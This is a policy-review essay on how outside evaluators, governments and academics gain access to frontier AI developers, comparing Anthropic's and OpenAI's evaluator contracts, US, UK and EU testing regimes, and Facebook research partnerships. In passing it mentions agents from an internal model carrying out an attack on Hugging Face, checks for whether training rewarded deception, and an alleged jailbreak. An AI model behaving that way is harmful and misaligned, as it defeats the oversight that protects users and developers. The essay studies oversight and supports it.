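In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seemed to have real permission to talk to employees. None has access to the Slack messages in which OpenAI's staff discuss their work. These would be particularly useful for investigating failures. For example, messages from late May could show what the team that first noticed the agents' activity thought and whom it told, so investigators would not have to rely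 on anyone's memory months later.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded evaluations yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. It added that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees and can ask the company for statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the evaluators were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

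### The dispute over Apollo's access

Within three weeks, in early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained publicly that OpenAI had interpreted the entire assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", namely reinforcement learning. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access OpenAI planned to give. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports Chen's view that evaluators had the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, along with the transcripts, the monitors and contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Chen was also disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence decisions while the two sides were still talking.

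Neither side identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused, and OpenAI didn't say which part of Meinke's statement was wrong. An outsider therefore can't tell whether OpenAI broke the agreement or kept to a narrow first stage that Apollo hoped to widen.

Whoever is right about the agreement, the scope of access limits what can be checked. Transcripts from one reinforcement learning run could reveal whether its rewards encouraged deception. They couldn't establish Apollo's third claim, that models had behaved well during internal use, because that evidence is in the records of employees' everyday work with the models. Nightingale's researchers called the access "insufficient" in a memorandum and predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion.

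Such a report would still be somewhat useful. Apollo insisted on what it calls "meta-transparency", the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, and Meinke's complaint suggests that Apollo can use this right before the final report. An evaluator without this right might have had to stay silent or resign.

Apollo accepted the limits knowingly. In September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that meaningful testing required access equivalent to an employee's. Its November agreement was only a pilot "towards" embedded evaluation, and Apollo acknowledged that the terms fell short of that standard. OpenAI had other evaluators to choose from, and refusing would have left Apollo without access to those training records.

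### How the contracts compare with the forum's conditions

The terms for METR at Anthropic and for Apollo at OpenAI are public in enough detail to compare with the forum's five conditions.

| Condition | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Independence and editorial control | METR takes no payment, and Anthropic can't veto its findings | Apollo reaches its own conclusions, but OpenAI must attest to some of the evidence |
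| Several organizations with different expertise | One organization has full access; others have less | Four organizations, each with a narrow task |
| Openness and limited redaction | Redaction categories fixed in advance; METR can object publicly | OpenAI can redact confidential information; Apollo can explain the effect |
| Protection from retaliation | No public guarantee known | No public guarantee known |
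| Access like that of senior risk staff | Largely met, except for architecture | Not met |

Anthropic comes closer to meeting the conditions overall, mostly because of the fifth. OpenAI does better on the second because its evaluators use different methods and those other than METR don't depend on METR's judgement. Neither company is known to have promised evaluators direct communication with its board. This may matter most when an evaluator finds something urgent that it can't yet publish.

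This comparison probably makes Anthropic's terms look slightly better than they are. OpenAI's evaluators have publicly described the limits they work under, and one has complained about them, whereas most of what is known about METR's position comes from Anthropic's own announcement. No report from the embedded team is known to have appeared by early December, so outsiders can't yet judge how Anthropic uses its right to redact.

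Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's programme because the company admitted these evaluators voluntarily, but he insists that it doesn't fulfil Altman's pledge. That seems right. The forum's conditions are also voluntary, and a company that ignores them loses only some goodwill.

### Who pays the evaluators

METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment from the companies apart from free access and tokens. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but a donor who owned shares in a developer would still have an interest in METR's findings. Anthropic's plan to go public makes such shareholdings worth disclosing.

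It is less clear who pays for the other evaluators' work. Infobae describes Apollo as under contract to OpenAI, which also supplies the computing power for Apollo's tests. An ordinary fee would not break the forum's first condition, which forbids only payment that depends on the findings. Apollo also offers its own monitoring tool, Watcher. If it sold Watcher to a developer it was examining, the condition on other business could apply.

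Goodfire's position is more awkward. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but OpenAI's interest still gives it some reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. A sale would disqualify it under the forum's conditions, since no developer should own an evaluator.

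Accenture, Faculty's parent company, has the clearest conflict. It has partnered with Anthropic to help large businesses adopt Claude, so it benefits when they do. If Faculty found that Claude was unsafe for a common business use, Accenture could lose work. Unless Accenture's business with Anthropic is insignificant, Faculty fails the forum's first condition and also fits poorly with Anthropic's own requirement that evaluators have no financial or operational dependence on the company. This holds even though Faculty's researchers may be scrupulous and a consulting group has plenty of other income.

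Faculty could still do good technical work, as other contractors do. Anthropic would be more accurate if it called them contractors and reserved the word "independent" for evaluators with no such ties.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI had dismissed three employees who worked on safety by the time it announced the four agreements. All three said afterwards that they feared the company was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two outside organizations that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back."

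Korbak knew from experience what outside investigators needed, so his criticism of the new terms deserves attention, though having just lost his job may have influenced it. Boise State Public Radio, which reported the dismissals, included OpenAI's defence of the evaluation programme but no explanation from the company for dismissing the three. The timing and Korbak's role raise the suspicion that contact with evaluators led to the dismissals, but they don't show that it did.

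Even an unfounded suspicion that someone was punished for working closely with outsiders could discourage other employees from telling an evaluator about a problem. The forum's conditions protect evaluators from retaliation but give no explicit protection to the employees who talk to them. METR's proposal of 14 October partly fills this gap by asking for private interviews, in which the company wouldn't learn who had said what. Under OpenAI's terms for Apollo, the company chooses which employees Apollo talks to and formal conversations go on record, so an employee could hardly expect to remain anonymous.

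### Whether six people are enough

Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs as saying, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He welcomed Anthropic's decision but warned that employee-level access brings as much material as an employee receives, and that a small team would spend most of its time keeping up with it. He added that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security was much more enthusiastic, calling the arrangement the kind of oversight that people had been asking for. Both men run or work for companies that sell security services, and neither had taken part in the evaluation.

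Six people working full time for four months would do about 100 person-weeks of work, roughly 30 times as much as either David Rein's visit to Anthropic or the inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. Rein found several previously unknown weaknesses on his own, so a team of six should find more.

Krell objects that a team can infer little about the areas it doesn't have time to reach from its findings in those it does. In his experience of auditing large organizations, the remainder is "sampling error dressed up as assurance". This is true if auditors look wherever seems most interesting, but if they draw records at random, they can calculate the error. Suppose each of the six reads 20 randomly chosen records a day for 50 days, and none of the 6,000 records shows a certain fault. By the 3/n rule, the 95% upper bound on the share of records with that fault is 0.05%, whether the company holds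 a million records or a billion.

Random sampling can miss a single severe case that might matter more than thousands of minor ones. It also requires a complete set of records. METR's first transcripts at OpenAI left out most of the relevant activity, so adding more readers would not have uncovered it.

The terms of access matter more than team size for measuring how often something happens. Team size matters more for work that can't rely on sampling, such as interviewing staff, reading code and following up each alarm. It also matters when things change quickly. Krell would judge Anthropic by whether the number of evaluators grows with the models' abilities, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is known to have promised that.

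### Where universities stand

No university is among the organizations that Anthropic or OpenAI has named, and none is known to have employee-level access to any frontier developer as of early December 2026. Many professors signed the forum's letter, including Geoffrey Hinton of Toronto, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Stephen Casper of Harvard, but they did so in a personal capacity and did not commit their universities. The signatories ask developers to give independent researchers other, broader kinds of access, and warn against treating embedded evaluators as a replacement for that access.

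The current contracts would suit universities poorly. A university whose researchers rely on a developer's free accounts and credits would have to determine whether these count as significant business under the forum's first condition. Academics also need to publish evidence that others can check, and McCandlish admits that Anthropic's redactions made this harder in METR's case. The isolation of METR's team would be a particular problem for doctoral students, who have to show their work to supervisors and examiners.

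Narrower assignments look more realistic. A university group could review one chapter of a risk report, as SecureBio is doing, or look for gaps in a developer's tests, as Transluce is. But Anthropic's first-tier evaluators need the company's approval to publish, and many universities would refuse such a contract. The second tier would suit them better because it allows publication without approval, but Anthropic has not yet named anyone who holds it. For now, a professor who wants to see a frontier developer as its employees do would do better to take leave and join an evaluator, as others have done to join the developers.

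## Access held or required by governments

A developer that dislikes an evaluator's terms can end the talks or let the contract lapse, but a government is harder to refuse. A government can also pay its own examiners, handle classified information and, in principle, make access compulsory. The British and American institutes that test frontier models before release have nonetheless relied on developers' consent, and it became clear in 2026 that the British institute also needed the US government's consent.

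### How the UK and US institutes obtain models

The British government set up the AI Security Institute in 2023. The institute tests models on a voluntary basis, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee in September 2026 that "trusted relationships" let it test a range of models that mark jumps in the whole industry's abilities. The institute is the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates powerful models, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Public funding removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but the institute still needs to stay on good terms with the companies because it can't compel them to hand over models.

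The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also depends on agreements. In August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, OpenAI and Anthropic signed memoranda promising it access to models before and after their public release. The memoranda were not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. Both companies have since renegotiated them, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed their own agreements in May 2026.

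CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced safeguards or none. Staff from other government agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released. NIST's announcement doesn't mention weights or training data, so CAISI may still have only black-box access, though this is much better than the access a professor gets with an ordinary account.

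CAISI has no permanent legal standing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. A bipartisan Senate bill would authorize it to develop standards and performance benchmarks (FedScoop, *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed*), but Congress hadn't passed such a law when the companies signed their testing agreements in May.

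Collin Burns, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, lost his post as director of CAISI four days after starting. He had given up his Anthropic shares and moved across the country to take the job. Tom's Hardware cites a Washington Post report that White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute. It is fair to worry that an examiner may be loyal to a former employer. But if officials were really concerned about the dispute, the government had its own conflict of interest, and an independent examiner needs protection from the government as well as from the companies.

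An executive order of 2 June 2026 added a second channel for US government access to models. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says the order told the Treasury, working with the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency, to write a classified test of models' cyber abilities and decide which scores make a model a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government early access to such a model for up to 30 days. The administration had reportedly considered mandatory review, but the order cannot be read as authorising compulsory licences or permits, according to a clause quoted in Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

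The White House finalized its voluntary framework for testing AI models in August but still hadn't published it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Secrecy protects the test questions but also prevents academics from checking whether the test is any good.

### What the institutes publish

The UK AI Security Institute works on a voluntary basis, yet it publishes a fair amount about its work. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* combines two years of results and concludes that performance in some areas doubles every eight months. This sort of report is useful for following the field as a whole, but less useful to someone deciding whether to trust a particular model, who needs to know which version the institute tested, for how long and with which safeguards.

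The British and American institutes published joint reports on individual models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, in late 2024. CAISI has published detailed evaluations of Chinese models such as DeepSeek's, whose weights it could download without permission. Its results also go to government agencies and to the developers, who can use them to make what NIST describes as voluntary product improvements. But CAISI has completed far more evaluations than it has described publicly, so the public has to take much of the testing on trust, as it does with METR's redacted reports.

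### A persuasion study by academics and the UK institute

The institute has been more open when it works with universities. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models could change people's minds better than skilled humans could. Five of its eight authors work at the institute, and three of those five also have posts at Oxford. The others are at Oxford, Stanford and the London School of Economics. The team first released the paper in June 2026 and later added a follow-up survey.

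The four experiments ran between October 2025 and May 2026 and covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an unidentified partner, then rated the proposal again. A computer randomly assigned either an AI or a human to persuade them. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral subject, so the researchers could subtract any change that would have happened anyway. A typical persuasive chat lasted 14 minutes.

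The AI did better than every group of human persuaders, even though the best persuaders could win £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, also chose the ten proposals themselves and had about eight hours of paid preparation.

| Human persuaders | Number | AI's lead, in points on the 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 132 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 87 | 5.6 |
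| Elite debaters | 56 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 5.9 |

Forty-three of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. They still trailed it by 4.1 points. Its lead disappeared when the researchers made it write at a debater's speed and length, about 50 words every minute and a half instead of nearly 300 almost instantly. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12, so the advantage probably came from the amount of information. Accuracy seemed to matter much less, because false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

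In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as more than three times as effective. The AI was clearly more effective, but the exact multiple is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

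Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human canvassers' effect was too small to detect. Neither had a detectable effect on a second donation. The participants were also paid to sit through a long text chat with a stranger, which few voters would do.

The new experiments needed only black-box access, not the UK AI Security Institute's early access to models, so in principle a university could have run them alone. The researchers used six commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and controlled them only with written instructions. They took the instructions for political topics from earlier work by the institute and several universities. That work tested 19 models on more than 76,000 people, according to the institute's *How do AI models persuade?*.

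Money would have been the larger obstacle. Paying participants £12 an hour for the conversations would have cost roughly £50,000, before any bonuses or payments to debaters or canvassers (who earned £140 an hour). A developer's research credits wouldn't cover any of this. The institute funded the work and supplied engineers, and the developers had no say in what the team published.

The partnership limited what other academics can check. The team shared its code, the data behind its results and 24 example conversations, but the institute's policy forbids giving the remaining transcripts to third parties. Hackenburg and colleagues explain that the transcripts often contain personal data and could help someone train a more persuasive model. Both reasons are sound, but without the full set of transcripts, another university can redo the statistics but can't check whether the software counted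 the claims correctly.

In June, the month the paper came out, Anthropic released models more capable than those in the study, and the US government promptly made them unavailable to foreign researchers.

### How Washington restricted access in 2026

Anthropic received a government directive about Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June 2026, days after their launch (Albergotti, *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, 2026). The directive told the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States", including Anthropic's own foreign employees. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent it (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

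Anthropic responded by disabling both models for everyone because it saw no other way to comply, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic blocks most advanced AI models after US bars foreign use* (2026). The newspaper says the government was concerned about an alleged jailbreak. Anthropic said the government had cited national security without giving specific details, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). It isn't clear exactly when the restriction ended.

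The directive treated the models as an export. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises companies to consider whether they need controls to check their users' nationality. Such controls would be very disruptive for universities, even in the United States. A Berkeley laboratory with an Indian doctoral student and a Canadian postdoctoral researcher would have to exclude both from its experiments, or use another model. Research credits and a safe harbour would not help them, because the restriction would be based on nationality.

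Later in the year, Anthropic didn't give the UK institute Mythos 5.1, which the company said was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". On 25 September, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described the wider policy as Anthropic's second refusal in a month to submit a model. Politico had just reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until US authorities had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

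A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to examine new models and secure US systems before sharing the models with partners. This argument has some merit. If a model can find unknown weaknesses in widely used software, the country that tests it first has a chance to repair its systems before others learn of the weaknesses. But British systems run much of the same software, and the UK institute, a close ally's testing agency, had handled unreleased models for years. For example, it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

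The administration dropped the request within weeks. The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* relayed the Telegraph's report of the reversal on 11 October, and the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed it the next day. He was confident that the institute could test the latest models. But when Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, he replied that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

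The June directive was an order, whereas the September message was only a request. Anthropic still appears to have followed the request, and the British had no legal right to object. An often-cited advantage of voluntary access is that a company can agree to it quickly and without legislation, but anyone with influence over the company can also end it quickly. Even a short delay can be serious, because a test done after a model's release can't affect the decision to release it.

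For researchers outside the United States, the safest option is an openly released model, because nobody can withdraw copies they have already downloaded. For closed models, they depend on an American company and, in at least some years, on the American government. A British professor working with the UK institute would have lost access to Mythos 5.1 when everyone else there did. Countries that want a dependable role in oversight need either a treaty with the United States or their own law that companies can't ignore without losing customers.

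### European powers and the code of practice

The European Union has such a law. Legislators in several American states have tried other approaches, and Congress is considering one.

| Measure | Legal force | Who examines | Could a university qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Binding, with fines | The Commission's AI Office or independent experts it appoints | Individual academics could, if independent of AI providers |
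| EU code of practice | Voluntary to sign | Qualified evaluators from outside the company | Yes, with relevant experience and good information security |
| Illinois SB 315 | Binding | A third party that the developer hires every year | Probably, if it meets the independence requirement |
| California SB 813, 2025 version | Bill | Private bodies that the state designates | Possibly, by founding or joining such a body |
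| California AB 1405, 2025 version | Bill | Auditors who enrol with the state | Probably, by enrolling |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | Licensed verification organizations | Depends on the conditions for a licence |
| White House accord | None | An external auditor | Possibly, if a company chose one |

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model when the developer's documents are not enough to show whether it is complying with the Act, or to investigate a systemic risk, for example after the Commission's panel of scientific advisers raises an alarm. The Commission can request access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since August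 2026.

This gives academics a more secure route to a closed model than any company contract. The experts must have up-to-date scientific or technical knowledge and be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. A professor on leave at OpenAI clearly couldn't serve. It is less obvious whether a professor should be eligible if their department relies on free ChatGPT accounts, or if they hope for a job at Anthropic. A strict independence rule would exclude many of the people who know the subject.

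The Commission decides when to use this power and whom to appoint, so a university that finds something worrying can't start an investigation itself. The Act also applies mainly to models that companies place on the European market. It may therefore not cover an internal model that a company never meant to release, like the one that supplied most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified, independent evaluators assess models with systemic risks, in addition to doing their own tests. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process, or if they search early for suitable evaluators and find none. In the second case,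 they must allow for the extra uncertainty. A shortage of outside experts can therefore excuse a company from this requirement, and that exception becomes harder to use as more university groups become qualified.

Evaluators need expertise in the particular risk, experience in testing models and adequate information security. Many university groups have the expertise, but fewer have tested frontier models, and many would have to improve their security. After release, the code's signatories should also give a sufficient number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable versions of their models and to the versions with the fewest safeguards. They promise not to retaliate legally or technically against these evaluators for testing and publishing within certain rules. For the evaluators it covers, this promise is close to the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024.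 Meta refused to sign the code.

The EU has separate rules that open social media platforms' data to researchers. Unlike the AI Act, those rules give academics a right to apply for access themselves.

### Audits under state law

Illinois' SB 315 requires annual audits, even if no one has raised a concern. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, as companies do with their financial auditors, which creates a conflict of interest.

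A university could probably be the auditor, though this may be a poor use of a university. In a compliance audit, the auditor checks whether a company did what the law requires, mostly by reading documents, checking records and interviewing staff, and does so again the following year. Accounting and consulting firms do this for a living, but academics rarely do it, and few would probably win promotion for it. A computer science professor might be more useful as a specialist whom the auditor hires to answer a specific technical question, such as whether a monitoring system works.

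The 2025 versions of two California bills deal with auditors. SB 813 would have the state designate private organizations to certify AI developers' safety practices. AB 1405 would have AI auditors enrol with a state agency and would set rules on their conduct and independence. Neither bill would make audits compulsory. Enrolment alone would identify the auditors and give the public somewhere to complain, but it wouldn't show whether the auditors are competent. A university could enrol as an auditor or help found a certifying body, unless its dealings with AI companies disqualified it.

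### The FRONTIER Act and the White House accord

Congress may replace some of these rules. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On 23 July they and other members introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set national standards for audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that depend on a developer's size. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that one aim is to avoid a patchwork of state rules, so the Act might end Illinois' annual audits.

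According to Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed the idea and campaigns for it, the bill would license competing organizations to verify whether developers have adequately reduced catastrophic risks, and the government could revoke the licences of unreliable verifiers. The threat of revocation would give verifiers a reason to be careful, which Illinois' auditors may lack. But Fathom wants the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

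If a licence required permanent staff, insurance and the ability to examine a company at short notice, few universities could qualify on their own, but several might qualify jointly. How to design a licensed profession and who should pay for it are matters for the proposals for a permanent institution.

OpenAI backed the House bill in September (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). On 7 October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published principles that include a federal testing role (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). Academics could work for a licensed verifier under the House bill, while under Cantwell's plan they might advise a government laboratory or join its staff. Neither chamber is known to have passed either plan.

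On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which no court can enforce. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* that the accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. In October Trump's new AI task force went further and said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Business Times.

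The accord gives outsiders no right of access. A university could act as the external auditor only if a company invited it, and the company could later choose someone else. The accord could still help, because a board committee would be a natural place for an embedded evaluator to report urgent findings.

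## Academic access to social media data

Social media researchers depended on companies for their data well before AI researchers did. Facebook, renamed Meta in 2021, has records of which posts each user saw, but outsiders can see only public posts. *Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research* contrasts this with the drug, tobacco and food industries, where academics can often generate their own data. Academics who want to study closed AI models are in much the same position as those who study Facebook. Since 2018, academics have tried two arrangements with the company, and the EU has made some access a legal right.

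### Social Science One

In 2018, news broke that an academic had sold data on Facebook users to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, in breach of his agreement with Facebook. Within days, Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford were designing a safer way for academics to use Facebook's data. They founded Social Science One to run it.

Company employees and consultants could see everything they needed but usually had to ask permission to publish, while university researchers could publish freely but couldn't get the data. In *A New Model for Industry–Academic Partnerships*, King and Persily (2019) proposed dividing these privileges between two groups of academics. A few senior scholars would sign confidentiality agreements, learn how Facebook's data and systems worked, and give up the right to publish from that access without approval. Other academics would apply for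 particular datasets and publish freely. The senior scholars would choose projects after peer review, vouch for the data, and tell the public if Facebook broke its side of the agreement.

Facebook kept considerable influence, although it didn't choose the researchers. It appointed the two chairs jointly with the foundations funding the research. The general topic needed Facebook's agreement, and the company could intervene if a project threatened users' privacy or the company's legal position or trade secrets. Its description of the topic was "entirely prospective", covering only upcoming elections, so the research would not examine the 2016 US election, which had caused much of the public concern.

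Eight foundations with different political outlooks, including the Charles Koch Foundation and the Omidyar Network, pooled their money. No study depended on a single donor, and no researcher took money from Facebook.

AI developers could adopt the same division for their logs. Evaluators already working inside a company could tell a university which records it needed and whether the company had supplied all of them. But those evaluators would have to give up some of the freedom to publish that the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions are meant to protect. Levi and Rajala (2020), in *Alternatives to Social Science One*, considered such a third party reasonable for highly sensitive data about individuals, but doubted that it suited every kind of data.

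### How privacy protection delayed and altered the data

King and Persily expected the first dataset to take about two months, but it took twenty. They write in *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research* that they spent most of that time negotiating with Facebook over its "increasingly conservative" views of privacy law. Facebook sometimes argued that EU data protection rules and its settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission barred researchers from analysing data on individuals, even with names removed. King and Persily disagreed but accepted that Facebook had just paid a $5 billion fine and would face the consequences if they were wrong.

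In September 2019 Social Science One released an interim dataset of about 32 million web links, which showed little more than how often people had shared each one publicly. Three months later the chairs and their European advisers used their right to complain. Social Science One's *Public statement from the Co-Chairs and European Advisory Committee* called the interim data "extremely limited in scientific value" and said Facebook was far from giving academics adequate access. Some of the foundations had already threatened to withdraw.

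The full dataset followed in February 2020. It covered 38 million links and contained more than 10 trillion numbers about the kinds of people who had viewed, shared or reacted to them. Facebook's staff had been working on it for many months, so it is hard to tell whether the public complaint made any difference.

Facebook had insisted on differential privacy, a method that hides individuals by adding random noise to data. In its standard form, the method guarantees that adding or removing any one person's data changes the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise.

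The noise distorts research unless researchers correct for it. Suppose a scholar uses a noisy measure of how often people saw a link to predict how often they shared it. If the true values have variance V and the noise has variance N, the estimated slope shrinks on average to V/(V + N) of its real size. With V = 4 and N = 1, the effect would look 20% smaller on average. In more complicated analyses, noise can also exaggerate an effect or reverse its sign, according to *Statistically Valid Inferences from Differentially Private Data Releases*. King and his colleagues wrote software to correct these errors, but the corrected results were less certain than results from the original data, roughly as if researchers had a large sample instead of the full dataset.

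The dataset also left out any link that people had shared publicly fewer than 100 times. In an addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) restate their earlier finding that this omission made fake news look up to four times as common among clicks as it was. People who saw a fake story were more likely to share it publicly, so more fake stories passed the threshold. The team discovered the distortion by comparing Facebook's data with figures from Nielsen, an audience research company. A similar threshold in an AI developer's logs would first remove the rarest failures, which are often the ones an evaluator is looking for.

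### Half the American users were missing

In September 2021 Facebook admitted that the data it gave researchers accidentally left out US users with no detectable political leaning, who made up about half of its US users. According to The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021), academics had by then been using the data for two years in numerous studies.

ETCentric's *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data* (2021) credits Fabio Giglietto, a social media researcher at an Italian university, with discovering the flaw. He compared the dataset with a report on widely viewed posts that Facebook published that August, and the two didn't match. METR's investigators later used the same kind of check to find the gap in OpenAI's transcripts.

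When Allen and colleagues repeated their analysis with the corrected data, fake news fell from 10% of clicks to 7%, compared with 2.5% in Nielsen's figures. Their main conclusion held, although the overstatement fell from about four times Nielsen's figure to about three. The error had made Facebook look worse than it was, so deliberate deception is unlikely. But the senior scholars who were supposed to vouch for the data missed it. Privileged access to a company's staff and systems evidently doesn't replace comparing its data with independent records.

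### The 2020 election study

While the first project was still producing results, Facebook and a group of academics began a second, on the 2020 US presidential election. King and Persily say in *New Data, New Datasets, New Research Projects* that they selected Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University to lead it. Stroud and Tucker then chose 15 more academics. Facebook (2020) set out the terms for dividing the work.

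| Matter | The academics | Facebook (later Meta) |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the studies | Final say within agreed limits | Helped to design them; could refuse on privacy or legal grounds |
| Raw data on individual users | No access | Its own researchers handled the data |
| Interpretation and wording | Final say; an academic led every paper | Could remove confidential or personal information, but had no veto |
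| Money | No pay from the company | Paid for the research |

Both sides also registered their hypotheses and methods before they began and agreed to publish these plans with the results, which made it harder for either side to hide an unwelcome finding. NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, surveyed participants six times between September 2020 and February 2021.

The payment rule protected the academics from an obvious conflict of interest, but it also kept them from using the raw data. Many scholars who work with social media companies become temporary employees, which gives them that access. The academics in this study refused any such tie. They could check the code and watch on a shared screen as Meta's researchers ran an analysis, but they couldn't take the data away and explore it themselves.

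### Replacing the ranked feed

Facebook and Instagram normally rank posts with an algorithm that predicts what each user will want to see. Andrew Guess of Princeton and his colleagues tested the effect of showing the newest posts first instead. According to Princeton SPIA (2023), they studied 23,000 consenting Facebook users and 21,000 consenting Instagram users from October to December 2020, moving a sample of them to the chronological feed and leaving the others on the ranked feed.

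*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports that people given the new feed spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and those on Facebook saw less uncivil language. But three months with the new feed did not significantly change their political knowledge, their views on issues or their dislike of the other party.

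A companion experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, gave a similar result. It cut 23,377 users' exposure to like-minded sources by about a third and found no measurable effect on eight attitudes the researchers had chosen in advance.

These experiments are strong evidence on the narrow question they tested, because random assignment makes it unlikely that some other difference between the groups explains the results. But three months is a short time to change a political identity, especially at the height of an election campaign. The experiments also changed the feeds of a few people while almost everyone around them kept the ranked version, so politicians and publishers had no reason to change what they posted. They might have one if Facebook dropped ranking for everyone.

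Facebook had expected the first results in mid-2021 at the earliest. Four papers appeared in July 2023, and a primer by Tech Policy Press listed six of the planned 17 by December 2024. Other researchers can apply to reanalyse the study's data in a secure online system, according to ICPSR's *Data from U.S. 2020 Presidential Election Facebook and Instagram Study Now Available*. This lets them check the calculations, but they still depend on Meta for the underlying records.

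### "Independence by permission"

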